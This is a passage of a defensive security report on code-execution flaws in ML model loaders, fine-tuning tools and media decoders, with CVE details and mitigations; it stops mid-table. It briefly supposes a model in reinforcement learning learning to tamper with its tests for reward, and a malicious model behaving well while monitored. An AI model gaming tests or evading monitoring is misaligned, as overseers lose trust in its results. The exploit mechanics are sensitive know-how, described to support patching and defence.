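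**CVE-2025-49655.** Keras 3.11.0 closed two routes to code execution but introduced another. The `TorchModuleWrapper` layer lets a Keras model contain part of a PyTorch model, which Keras stores in the configuration as a pickle. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) shows that the layer loaded this pickle with `weights_only=False`, even in safe mode. The layer is a legitimate Keras class, so checking its name or type wouldn't block the attack. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on July 30, 2025, and Keras's developers published a fix two weeks later.

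### Further Keras flaws in 2026

CVE-2026-1669, from February 2026, is in the code that loads weights. Keras stores weights in HDF5, a scientific data format in which one file can refer to data in another. VersionEye's *Python/keras/3.13.1* reports that Keras followed these references, so loading a malicious weights file could copy any file readable by the user into the model's tensors. The attacker gets the contents only if he later sees the model's outputs or a saved copy of the model. Safe mode doesn't cover weights. Corgea also lists CVE-2026-0897, in which the same part of Keras allocates resources without limit.

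CVE-2026-1462 concerns `TFSMLayer`, which loads a separate model in SavedModel, TensorFlow's format for graphs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), the layer took that model's location from the configuration and loaded it even in safe mode. The attacker's code then ran during inference. OSV lists only version 3.13.0 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) lists every version before 3.13.2, which has the fix. GitLab's wider range is safer to act on.

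Two flaws from July 2026 affect programs that rebuild part of a model without calling `load_model`. Safe mode can be on, off or unset. OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) reports that the check on Lambda layers treated "unset" as "off". The setting is normally unset when a program rebuilds a single layer from its configuration or copies a model in memory. Corgea lists Keras 3.14.0 and 3.14.1 as affected and 3.15.0 as fixed.

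CVE-2026-12484 is the same mistake in `TorchModuleWrapper`. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) dates it to July 19. The description in OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) names version 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but its version list gives 3.15.0 and 3.12.3 as the fixed versions. A scanner that uses the list would not flag 3.15.0.

### Fine-tuning libraries

Fine-tuning usually starts with a model repository published on Hugging Face, which contains weights, configuration and sometimes Python code. The `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's libraries controls whether that code can run. With the setting off, a user would expect to load only data.

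CVE-2026-4372 is a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an attacker could set an internal field of `config.json` to the name of a repository they controlled. When a victim loaded the model with the standard call, the library downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the victim's privileges. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4372* attributes the flaw to Transformers accepting attributes from the file without filtering them, inadequately sanitising internal fields, and running downloaded kernels outside a sandbox.

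NVD lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, which disclosed the flaw, narrows this to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on systems where the `kernels` package is also installed. The flaw was in released versions for 187 days, from August 29, 2025 to March 4, 2026. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* repeats an estimate of 232 million downloads in that time. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people were exposed, because one automated system can download a package thousands of times.

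Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had three flaws in 2026 that share one cause. Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of Zafran Labs found that the library downloaded a model in two requests and checked `trust_remote_code` only during the first, The Hacker News reports.

1. Diffusers downloads the configuration file, which lists the model's parts.
2. It looks for custom code there. If it finds any and the user hasn't allowed it, it stops.
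3. It downloads the rest of the repository in another request.
4. It loads the parts, along with any custom code it now finds.

Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". The check in step 2 is useful only if step 4 loads the same files. In CVE-2026-45804, a repository's owner changes the configuration after the first request, so Diffusers checks one version and loads another. PyTorch's handling of column numbers in sparse matrices has the same kind of gap.

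The other two flaws, CVE-2026-44513 and CVE-2026-44827, don't depend on timing, which may be why they score 8.8 and the race condition scores 7.5. The attacker only has to put custom code somewhere the first step doesn't check. In CVE-2026-44827, the attacker names the code file `None.py`. Python uses `None` to mark a missing value, so the library probably converted the `None` that meant "no custom code" into text and then found the file with that name.

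Diffusers 0.38.0, released in early May 2026, fixes all three. The developers advise people who can't upgrade to check repositories for unexpected Python files before loading a local copy. It is safest to download everything once, check those files, and then load them without contacting the server again.

Nvidia's NeMo, a framework built on PyTorch, had a simple version of this flaw. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports Palo Alto Networks' finding that NeMo used a third-party library to create the objects specified in a model's metadata, so a malicious model's metadata could cause code to run. Nvidia fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23304, in NeMo 2.3.2. Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok used the library in the same way, and their developers fixed them in mid-2025. Palo Alto Networks had seen no attacks using these flaws by December 2025.

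### Complete attacks built from published flaws

A CVE entry often comes with a demonstration that only opens a command shell, which doesn't reveal how much an attacker could do. In their June 2026 study, Digregorio and colleagues turned the eight flaws from their search of the CVE catalogue into fuller attacks and used them to test a defence. They took four goals from earlier work on malicious TensorFlow models:

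- run code by planting a Python file that replaces a widely used library
- steal a private file
- reveal the victim's network address
- gain remote login

The eight flaws were CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch, the six Keras flaws from 2024 and 2025 in the table above, and another Keras flaw, CVE-2025-12058. Five of the Keras flaws allowed all four attacks. CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-12058 and the PyTorch flaw each allowed only part of one attack. With CVE-2025-12058, the researchers could do part of the file theft. According to Snyk, Keras 3.12.0 fixes CVE-2025-12058.

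Besides these 23 attacks, the researchers built four more from a weakness in `TFSMLayer` that nobody had disclosed when they ran their tests. They had noticed it while observing harmless models, and Keras's developers told them it was already known internally. CVE-2026-1462 is probably the same weakness.

The defence monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Harmless models make a small and predictable set of these calls. The researchers ran 600 models of their own and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, recorded the calls for loading and inference separately, and checked each new kind by hand to produce a list of 27 distinct entries. Any call not on the list for a given framework and stage raised an alarm.

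The defence detected all 27 attacks, as well as four published attacks on TensorFlow. The researchers then loaded 77,974 real model files from Hugging Face. The defence flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious.

These results have some limits:

- The researchers checked only the flagged files in the large scan, so they can't say how many malicious ones the defence missed.
- That scan covered loading but not inference, when the `TFSMLayer` and PyTorch attacks run.
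- It left out about 12% of the files because they needed extra software.
- The researchers switched off `safe_mode` and `weights_only` in their tests, so the results don't show how many of the attacks those modes would have stopped.
- The defence has no protection against a model that detects the monitoring and behaves well until it ends.

The researchers' version records a forbidden request but doesn't block it, so it has to run in an isolated test environment before anyone loads the model on an important machine.

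### Three ways to restrict a model file

| Remedy | Example | If the developers overlook a dangerous function | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-list of names | the Keras helper functions that 3.11.0 forbids | a file can call it | developers must find every dangerous function |
| Allow-list of names | the table in PyTorch's restricted unpickler | the loader refuses it | the loader also refuses many harmless models |
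| No callable references | safetensors | the file has no way to name it | code for the model's structure must come from elsewhere |

The original safe mode was a block-list with one entry, the marker for embedded bytecode. Block-lists, like scanners, miss whatever their developers didn't anticipate. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their CVE-2025-1550 demonstration to Hugging Face, with permission, several weeks after the flaw was disclosed, and only one of the site's four scanners flagged it.

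An allow-list is stronger, but its strength depends on what each entry covers. Keras 3.9 approved whole packages, which let in `get_file` and the function that turns off safe mode. The type check in 3.11.0 was stricter, but it couldn't protect against `TorchModuleWrapper`, a legitimate layer that unpickled its own settings. PyTorch's allow-list is much shorter and lists individual functions, and the one flaw in the restricted unpickler itself didn't come from a bad entry.

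The loader must also check the same name it later uses. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, asks users to approve any unfamiliar type in a file. Digregorio and colleagues found that for one kind of entry, Skops checked a module name and a function name together, then ignored the module and looked up the function somewhere else, so a user could approve a harmless name and load a dangerous function. Hugging Face labelled the demonstration file "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. Skops 0.12.0 fixed the flaw.

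Short allow-lists reject many harmless files. In the June 2026 study's test of 334 pickle models, `weights_only` refused all 59 malicious models, but also 117 (42.5%) of the 275 that the researchers considered harmless. Many of the refused models contained their structure as well as their weights, and the mode was never meant to load structure.

A format with no callable references removes the lookup that all these attacks depend on. But if the model's structure then has to come from Python code in the same untrusted repository, the user still has to trust that code. The format helps when the user already has the code from a trusted source, for example when loading new weights into a standard architecture from a well-known library.

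Even a weights file can contain links to other files on the disk, and in CVE-2026-1669 Keras followed them. A safe format has to exclude such links too. Safetensors does, because the positions in its header refer only to the same file.

Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python, because models are code. Keras's record supports this for any format that lets a file choose among a large library's functions, but the claim is too strong for models in general. XGBoost can save a decision-tree model as JSON with no executable code, because every such model has the same basic structure. ONNX, a format for moving neural networks between frameworks, describes a network using a limited set of predefined operators. Its graphs are well suited to making predictions but much less so to training, and some models can't be converted at all.

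## Which inputs to training and fine-tuning an attacker can control

A training run reads other inputs besides a model file. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, starts from random parameters and reads an enormous collection of text or images, much of it from strangers' websites. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model and uses a smaller, chosen dataset, so its inputs come less from the open web and more from whoever published the model.

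| Input | Stage | Who writes it | First code to handle it | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped text and documents | mostly pre-training | anyone with a website | parsers for web pages and PDFs | memory faults in a document interpreter |
| Scraped images, audio and video | mostly pre-training | anyone with a website | a media decoder, usually in C or C++ | memory faults in the decoder |
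| Dataset loading script | both | the dataset's publisher | Python | code execution, with no flaw needed |
| Tokenizer files | both | the operator or the model's publisher | a tokenizer library | token numbers past the end of the model's table |
| Base checkpoint | fine-tuning | the model's publisher | the checkpoint loader | bypasses of safe-loading modes |
| Adapter | fine-tuning | anyone who publishes one | the checkpoint loader | a loader call without a safe-loading mode |
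| Resume checkpoint | both | an earlier run, or anyone who can write to its disk | the checkpoint loader | a loader call without a safe-loading mode |
| Configuration | both | the operator or the model's publisher | a JSON parser, then a lookup of named classes | code that the configuration names |
| Hyperparameters | both | the operator, or a service's customer | the training script | oversized memory requests |
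| Messages from peer machines | both | the other workers, or anyone who can connect | the framework's network layer | stalled jobs, or code execution where the receiver unpickles messages |
| Model-written code | reinforcement learning | the model in training | a language interpreter | code execution, with no flaw needed |

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a larger model. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate. A resume checkpoint lets an interrupted run continue.

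An attacker who controls only plain text can do very little. The tokenizer converts any string into integers from its own vocabulary, and text on a web page can't make it produce a number outside that range. However, someone who supplies the tokenizer can create out-of-bounds indices by giving the vocabulary file more entries than the model's embedding table has rows.

A dataset loading script is a Python program that downloads and arranges the data. Running one means trusting its publisher as much as the author of any other software, even though the script may look like part of the data.

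When reinforcement learning is used to teach a model to program, a training script has the model write code, runs the code against tests, and rewards the model if the tests pass. The run therefore executes thousands of programs that no person has read. The operator has to isolate them as untrusted code, and the isolation has to hold even if the model learns to earn rewards by tampering with the tests.

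### Attacks on the machine and attacks on the model

Data can also harm a training run without exploiting a software flaw. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples that teach the model something false or give it a hidden behaviour. Every kernel works correctly, and the harm is in the trained parameters. Poisoning has its own literature and defences, and this report covers only flaws that let an attacker compromise the computer.

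If the script read all the data without updating any parameters, poisoning would have no effect, but a malicious image could still take over the process that decodes it.

PyTorch's developers blur this distinction in their security policy. They count a model as untrusted if its makers used data from unknown sources, and refer readers to two papers on poisoning. Since they also treat models as programs, nearly every large language model would count as untrusted code. But poisoned parameters in a safetensors file can't open a network connection by themselves. They become dangerous to the machine when another program acts on the model's output, as when a training script runs model-written code during reinforcement learning. Poisoned training data could teach the model to write harmful code.

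### How a stranger's picture reaches native code

Publishers of web-scale image collections often distribute a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures. Someone who trains on such a list has to process each entry.

1. A downloader fetches whatever is at the address. The person who controls the website at that moment chooses the bytes, even if the list's publisher saw a different picture there a year earlier.
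2. An image library recognises the format, usually from the first few bytes, and picks a decoder.
3. The decoder reads widths, lengths and offsets from the file, allocates memory and fills it with pixels.
4. The script resizes the picture to a standard size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, and adds it to a batch.

The framework's own kernels receive the picture only after step 4, when every batch has the same shape and every value is an ordinary pixel. An attacker who supplies a picture therefore has almost no way to trigger the kernel faults that make up most of TensorFlow's advisories. The numbers the attacker does control are all processed in step 3, by native code that the framework's developers may not have written. Filtering out offensive or low-quality pictures doesn't help, because the filter has to decode each picture first.

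An attacker needs to control only a tiny share of the data, because one malicious file can be enough to attack a machine, whereas poisoning usually needs enough examples to influence what the model learns. In a dataset of a billion image addresses, someone who controls one in ten million controls 100 images. If 100 machines divide the dataset at random, each image has a 1% chance of going to a particular machine, so that machine has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one of the attacker's images.

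The decoder often runs in a data loading process on the training machine, under the same user account as the rest of the job. An attacker who takes over that process can read the checkpoints and any cloud passwords stored there. The attacker is also inside the private network, where PyTorch's RPC workers run functions for anyone who can connect.

### TensorFlow's list of safe formats

TensorFlow's developers list eight formats they consider safe for untrusted data: the image formats PNG, BMP and GIF; WAV, which is usually uncompressed audio; RAW and RAW_PADDED, which are plain blocks of numbers; CSV, a text table; and PROTO, the protocol buffer format.

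The developers chose these formats based on the security history of the libraries that handle them. For untrusted data in any other format, they advise running the code that handles it in a sandbox, including everything in tensorflow-io, a companion package that reads many more file types. They give the example of a malicious video that exploits the video-handling code to run commands on the machine.

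JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, isn't on the list, so a team that followed the policy while training on web photographs would have to sandbox most of its decoding. TensorFlow's developers also don't accept a flaw as a vulnerability if it arises only from parsing data outside the eight formats.

A list like this applies only to one project's decoders. GIF is on it, but the GIF decoder in torchvision, PyTorch's companion image library, had a memory fault in 2026.

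### The torchvision GIF decoder

A GIF file stores its compressed pixels in blocks of up to 255 bytes, each preceded by its length. torchvision keeps the whole file in a tensor, and the function `read_from_tensor` copies the next piece when the decoder requests it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-65918 Detail* (2026), the function passed the requested length to the copying routine without limiting it to the number of bytes left in the tensor.

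If a block declares 255 bytes but the file ends after 10, the function copies those 10 bytes and then 245 more from whatever lies after the tensor on the heap. The decoder treats them as compressed picture data. The usual fix is to copy the smaller of the requested length and the remaining length.

A damaged file can trigger the flaw even without an attacker. NVD lists truncated files among the triggers, and an interrupted download can leave one on disk. A crawl of a billion pictures will contain some incomplete files.

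VulnCheck, which issued the CVE number, scored the flaw 7.1, with high harm to availability and low harm to confidentiality. The harm to confidentiality matters even less during training, because the stray bytes become odd-looking pixels in one example and nobody sends the decoded picture back to the person who made the file. A service that returns thumbnails of uploaded GIFs would be much more exposed. The likely harm to a training job is a crash that recurs until someone removes the file.

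According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-65918*, a researcher reported the flaw privately on June 10, PyTorch's developers merged the fix on June 22, and the flaw was publicly disclosed on July 23. For the 31 days between the fix and the disclosure, anyone who read the source code changes could see the fix, but users had no advisory telling them to update. NVD lists every release through 0.28.0 as affected. Debian's *CVE-2026-65918* marks the torchvision packages in three Debian releases as vulnerable, including version 0.21.0 in "trixie".

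### Pillow

Many Python projects decode images with Pillow, a library that supports dozens of formats. Mistral's *Images*, part of the documentation for the French AI company's preprocessing library, states that the library decodes images with Pillow, accepts every format Pillow does, and can download images from a URL. Each supported format adds a decoder that an attacker can trigger by supplying a file in that format.

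Pillow 13.0.0, released on October 16, 2026, fixed an unusually large number of flaws. GitLab (2026) counts 17 advisories rated high or critical, 3 of them critical. Two of the 17 have no CVE number, so a scanner that matches only CVE numbers will miss them. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) describes four of the flaws, which differ greatly in how much they matter to a training run.

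| Flaw | What triggers it | Demonstrated result | Reachable from a scraped picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow in FlashPix (FPX) files | opening the file | the attacker's command runs | yes, if the optional `olefile` package is present |
| CVE-2026-112403, lossless JPEG | making a thumbnail | crash | yes, if the script makes thumbnails this way |
| CVE-2026-112393, compressed TIFF | saving a picture as TIFF to memory | crash, or code execution with a second flaw | only if the script re-encodes pictures as TIFF |
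| CVE-2026-112900, EPS files | opening a file with a hostile name | commands run | only if the script keeps the stranger's file name |

The FlashPix flaw is the most serious of these for anyone who trains on web images. FlashPix is an old, little-used format, but Pillow recognises it by its content, so an attacker can name the file `cat.jpg`. A single call to `Image.open`, the ordinary way to read a picture, triggers the flaw.

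The EPS flaw received the most attention and a score of 9.2, although Pillow's maintainers rated it moderate. EPS images are PostScript programs, which Pillow draws by running a separate interpreter, Ghostscript. Pillow passed the file's name to Ghostscript without checking it, and Ghostscript can treat certain names as instructions. The maintainers' rating suits training pipelines better. Most pipelines name or number files themselves or decode images straight from memory, so an attacker cannot control the name.

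An upgrade may take a while to reach users. GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026) reported that Debian 12 and 13 still had the EPS flaw, with no fix available, ten days after the release. It also notes that Pillow is often installed as a dependency of a machine-learning toolkit, so users may not have chosen it.

The October release followed other security fixes that year. In February, Pillow 12.1.1 fixed a flaw in its decoder for Photoshop (PSD) files that, according to Ubuntu's *USN-8047-1* (2026), could crash the program or possibly run an attacker's code. Pillow's release notes, *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026), describe an endless loop in the decoder triggered by an EPS file with a negative byte count. An endless loop can be worse for a training job than a crash because the process stays alive while the other workers wait for data that never arrives.

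Scripts can avoid much of this by refusing formats they don't need. Coopersmith's *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990* mentions that the `formats` setting of `Image.open` can exclude PSD files, and GitLab recommends allowing only PNG and JPEG. GitLab's restriction would block the FlashPix, EPS and PSD decoders, but not the lossless JPEG flaw.

### Documents and video

A file can reach Ghostscript without using the EPS flaw. iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* (2026) reports a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found with the help of AI. A crafted PostScript file could switch off Ghostscript's protected mode, which is supposed to stop documents from accessing files or running commands. The attacker gives the file a name ending in .jpg or .png, but libraries such as Pillow still pass it to Ghostscript because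 they check its contents.

This flaw is a worse problem for image collections than the file-name flaw, because the attacker needs to control only a file's contents. It affects only machines with an unpatched Ghostscript. The fixed version, 10.08.0, was released on September 8, two months before the CVE entry. Removing Ghostscript from machines that load training data prevents both attacks, and a run that trains on photographs does not need it.

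Scraped documents supply both text and pictures, and PDFs can contain images in several formats. SC Media's *Critical Ghostscript vulnerability allows remote code execution* describes a heap overflow in Ghostscript, CVE-2026-39919, that occurs when a PDF contains a JPEG 2000 image with certain properties. A pipeline that only needs a PDF's text might still render the page, for example to recognise scanned text, and so run the image decoder.

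Most software that reads video relies on FFmpeg, a set of decoders for hundreds of formats. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) explains a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a video-editing format. The flaw occurs because two pieces of code round the same size differently, a kind of error that also appears in tensor kernels.

Video formats often store colour at half the vertical resolution of brightness, so FFmpeg allocates 16 rows of colour for a frame of 32 rows. The MagicYUV decoder processes the frame in horizontal slices, halving each slice's height and rounding up to get its rows of colour. The file sets the slice height, so a 32-row frame can be split into slices of 31 rows and 1 row, which need 16 + 1 = 17 rows of colour. The decoder then writes the last row past the end of the allocated memory.

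JFrog's researchers used a 50 KB video file to exploit a flaw in FFmpeg and run commands on a media server. SC Media's *FFmpeg vulnerability ‘PixelSmash’ could enable RCE via video file* reports that this worked only with address randomisation turned off. Linux has it on by default, so a crash is more likely. JFrog lists vLLM among the projects that inherited the flaw. FFmpeg 8.1.2 fixes it.

These decoder flaws have come closer to code execution than any published flaw in a TensorFlow or PyTorch kernel, and a stranger can reach them just by putting a file on a website. People also keep finding more of them. Anthropic found the lossless JPEG flaw in Pillow by using its model Claude to examine open-source software, and similar searches are likely to find others.

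### Decoding on a different machine

An operator can move step 3 off the training machines by having a separate, isolated job decode and resize every picture and write out the raw pixel values. A 224 by 224 picture with three one-byte colour values per pixel takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes, so the training script can reject any record of a different length. The script then reads only RAW data, one of TensorFlow's eight safe formats.

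A malicious picture might still take over the isolated job and poison the training data by altering other pictures that pass through it, but the training machines, their passwords and their checkpoints would stay out of reach. The drawback is that a billion pictures of this size need about 150 terabytes of storage, probably several times more than the same pictures as JPEGs. Saving the resized pictures as PNG files takes less room, but the training machine must then run a decoder again, although on files that the operator's own software wrote.

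### What fine-tuning services accept

Fine-tuning providers let customers train a model on the provider's GPUs. Any customer could be an attacker, so the provider has to decide which inputs in the table to accept.

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, splits training between the customer's processor and the provider's GPUs. The customer's Python script, data and reinforcement learning environments stay on the customer's machine. The script sends requests to run the model on examples, update its parameters, generate text or save a checkpoint. These requests therefore don't run model-written code on the provider's GPUs.

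Thinking Machines' *tinker.types* lists the data types that a customer can use, including training examples, tensors, images, optimizer settings and settings for LoRA, a common kind of adapter. It has types for saving, listing and downloading checkpoints but none for uploading one. The provider's loader therefore has no obvious need to open a file that a customer wrote, so a customer probably can't exploit the checkpoint flaws.

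Researchers often want to use their own loss function, the formula that measures the model's error. If they sent the function to the server, the server would have to run a stranger's code, as PyTorch RPC does. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains how its Tinker service avoids this.

1. The server runs the model and returns the log-probability of each token, which measures how strongly the model expected it.
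2. The customer's machine computes the loss from these numbers, along with how much the loss would change if each one changed slightly.
3. It sends only those rates of change back, and the server uses them as weights in its ordinary built-in loss.

Suppose the customer's loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2. The derivatives of the loss with respect to these are twice their values, −1 and −4. The built-in loss multiplies each log-probability by a weight and flips the sign, so the server receives weights of 1 and 4. The server's loss has a different value from the customer's but the same gradient with respect to the parameters, and training uses only the gradient. This method needs 50% more computation and can take up to three times as long.

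Customers still control some shapes and indices. For the built-in losses, each input tensor should have one number per token, so 1,000 tokens need 1,000 weights. But in Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.TensorData*, the customer can declare a tensor's number type and shape, and can send a sparse tensor in compressed sparse row layout, as a list of row pointers and a list of column numbers. Unchecked column numbers in this same layout caused problems in PyTorch. Fireworks, another provider, shows its customers how to send token IDs with an explicit shape.

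A customer can't choose the model's kernels but does choose some of the numbers that go into them, so a provider that accepts such tensors has to make the checks that TensorFlow's kernels often lacked. The declared shape must match the amount of data, the row pointers must never decrease, and every column number and token number must be within range. Missing one of these checks could be serious if the provider handles several customers' data in one process, because a neighbouring tensor might belong to another customer. None of this is evidence of a flaw in either service.

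The LoRA rank is a hyperparameter that directly sets the shape of the matrices being trained. LoRA leaves a large matrix unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones, whose shared dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 adds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, and rank 4,096 would add over 33 million. If a provider doesn't cap the rank, one customer can use up a GPU's memory.

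Tinker is stricter about images. Customers can send only PNG and JPEG files, and Thinking Machines' documentation on image input states that the service doesn't fetch images from URLs. The customer can declare how many tokens an image should produce, but Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ImageChunk* calls this number "only advisory", since the server counts the tokens itself and can reject a request that doesn't match. That is the right way to treat any size that an outsider declares. The server's image decoder is still the most exposed native code, but it has to handle only two formats, while Pillow supports dozens.

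OpenAI stopped new organisations from creating fine-tuning jobs in its self-serve system on May 7, 2026, and will stop existing customers from doing so on January 6, 2027. Customers who switch to running open-source tools on their own machines will have to check inputs themselves.

### Fine-tuning tools that load whatever the user names

LLaMA-Factory, an open-source tool for fine-tuning language models, has a web page where the user types the location of a checkpoint. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1576*, LLaMA-Factory passed that text to the training process as the adapter's location, and the process fetched a file named `value_head.bin` from the Hugging Face repository at that location. A value head is a small extra layer that some reinforcement learning methods use to predict rewards. LLaMA-Factory loaded the file with `torch.load` without requesting weights-only loading, so the file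 could run any code.

The flaw, CVE-2025-53002, affects LLaMA-Factory versions up to 0.9.3. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025), the omission mattered because LLaMA-Factory accepted any PyTorch version from 2.0, including those released before the default changed in 2.6. GitLab's entry says no fix is available, but NVD's *CVE-2025-53002 Detail* names 0.9.4 as the repaired version.

A stranger could exploit this by publishing an attractive adapter and waiting for someone to type its name, and the victim would see training proceed as usual. Anyone able to open the web page could also type the name themselves and take over the server. The score of 8.3 is based on an attacker with an ordinary account and no action by a victim, which fits the second case. A lab that shares one LLaMA-Factory page among its members gives each of them a way to run code on the server.

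The Transformers library had a similar flaw in its `Trainer` class, which many people use for fine-tuning. `Trainer` saves a resume checkpoint as a folder of files, including `rng_state.pth`, which records the state of the random number generators so that a resumed run continues with the same sequence. NVD's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail* (2026) reports that `Trainer` loaded this file without setting `weights_only=True`.

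The code made the call inside `safe_globals`, which only extends the allowlist and doesn't turn on weights-only loading, so it gave no protection with PyTorch versions before 2.6. The developers fixed the flaw in version 5.0.0rc3.

Most people resume only their own runs, so an attacker would need write access to the disk that holds the checkpoints, or would have to persuade someone to resume a run the attacker published. In the second case, a careful user might confirm that the weights are in safetensors format but overlook a small file of random-number settings beside them, and one unsafe file in the folder is enough to make loading unsafe.

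Other checkpoint values besides sparse indices can load safely and then do harm. TensorFlow's developers give the example of a model that builds a file path from text stored in its checkpoint. An attacker who changes this text can make the program read or write a different file, so the program has to check the path before using it.

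## What the number of published vulnerabilities measures

The yearly counts of published vulnerabilities follow the habits of reporters and developers at least as closely as they follow the code. TensorFlow's high count in 2021, its fall by 2024 and PyTorch's rise in 2025 are therefore not reliable measures of how dangerous each framework was. Most published entries concern kernels, and most of those are TensorFlow's, but outsiders usually reach training machines through decoders, checkpoints and network ports.

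### The totals

TensorFlow's developers number their advisories within each year. A copy of TensorFlow's list from October 2025 has 432 numbered advisories, the latest from 2023, and one older entry without a number. The website stack.watch, which draws on the US National Vulnerability Database, also has 432 entries for TensorFlow. The totals match by coincidence, because each source has entries that the other lacks and the two divide their entries differently between years.

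| Year | TensorFlow's own list | TensorFlow on stack.watch | PyTorch products on stack.watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | – | – |
| 2019 | 2 | 7 | – |
| 2020 | 34 | 35 | – |
| 2021 | 200 | 201 | – |
| 2022 | 170 | 164 | 1 |
| 2023 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 2026 | – | 0 (to April) | 4 (to November 22) |

Totals also depend on which records a tracker groups under a product name. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* lists 432 records, while *PyPI tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, a page on the same site for the Python package, lists 234. The first page lists a public exploit for 260 of its records, and the second lists none. "Exploit" here probably means a few lines of Python that crash the process. Neither page includes any entries from the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

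Another tracker, *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, has 403 entries, including one for Keras. One entry, from February 2026, is about how TensorFlow looks for its HDF5 library, although in April stack.watch still had no entries for 2026.

The PyTorch figures have the same problem. Of the four entries for 2026 on stack.watch, only two concern PyTorch itself, and both are checkpoint-loading flaws. The third is in torchvision's GIF decoder. The fourth and latest, from November 6, is in TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, where a local user could swap in their own code through a predictable temporary folder. Corgea lists 45 advisories for the `torch` package, but 13 of them repeat a CVE number already on the page. The 32 distinct CVE numbers include CVE-2024-7804, the RPC report that GitHub withdrew.

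### One mistake, fifteen advisories

In the batch for version 2.5.0, TensorFlow's developers published fifteen separate advisories for division by zero in TensorFlow Lite, including one each for `OneHot`, `Split` and `DepthToSpace`. In the next batch they published a single advisory for "division by 0 in most convolution operators". One advisory can therefore cover one line of code or a dozen kernels, so the number of advisories depends partly on how the developers group the flaws.

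The yearly totals also depend on the release calendar, because the developers held most fixes for a quarterly release. Grouped by affected version, the 2021 advisories fall into three batches of 108, 58 and 34, and the 2022 advisories into four batches of 59, 25, 59 and 27. All 20 advisories from 2023 belong to one release, so the drop from 170 to 20 is between a year with four batches and a year with one.

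### The 2021 list by outcome and reporter

The table classifies the 200 advisories of 2021 by their titles, which gives a rough picture of what went wrong. An advisory whose title names both a crash and a memory fault is counted as a memory fault.

| Outcome in the title | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Crash or hang | 116 |
| Out-of-bounds or arbitrary read | 12 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 2 |
| Memory fault, with no mention of reading or writing | 48 |
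| Missing or faulty validation, with no outcome named | 16 |
| Code execution | 2 |
| Other, such as integer overflow | 4 |

Divisions by zero and similar arithmetic faults make up 46 of the 116 crashes. The share of writes is certainly higher than two in 200, because "heap buffer overflow" can mean either a read or a write, and because some titles don't show how serious the fault is. The advisory for `SparseAdd` is called "Incomplete validation", although the missing checks could lead to a write outside the heap block. Both code execution entries are faults outside the kernels, one in a command-line tool for inspecting saved models and the other in code that loads YAML, a text format for configuration.

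Two security teams, at the Chinese companies Qihoo 360 and Baidu, reported 176 of the 200 flaws.

| Reporter | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 90 | 19 | 15 |
| Baidu | 84 | 3 | 0 |
| Brown University | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| TensorFlow's developers ("discovered internally") | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| Everyone else, and joint reports | 16 | 68 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 20 |

Baidu's contribution fell from 84 reports to 3 when its team moved on, which could have happened without any change in the code. Brown's 41 reports came from two people. One of them, Neophytos Christou, reported 35 and is also an author of *IvySyn*, the fuzzer whose results led to 39 CVE numbers. That project therefore probably produced more than a fifth of TensorFlow's advisories for 2022.

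Thirty of the 39 vulnerabilities that the developers found themselves were published together, for version 2.8.0, and most of the thirty concern code that reads, checks and rewrites graphs. A project whose developers search their own code and publish what they find looks worse than one whose developers don't search, or fix bugs without publishing them.

### Two definitions of a vulnerability

The number of published vulnerabilities depends as much on what the developers count as on who is looking. An older copy of TensorFlow's security policy calls it incorrect behaviour for the framework "to access memory it does not own, or to terminate in an unclean way", and counts any bug with such an effect as a vulnerability, whoever triggers it. Judging by their titles, nearly nine in ten of the 2021 advisories describe such bugs.

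Under TensorFlow's present policy, memory corruption in an operator counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". Other flaws count only if they occur in uses the policy describes as safe. The two versions of the policy agree on some cases and differ sharply on others.

| Event | Older policy | Present policy |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel reads past its memory when a program calls it directly with bad arguments | vulnerability | not a vulnerability |
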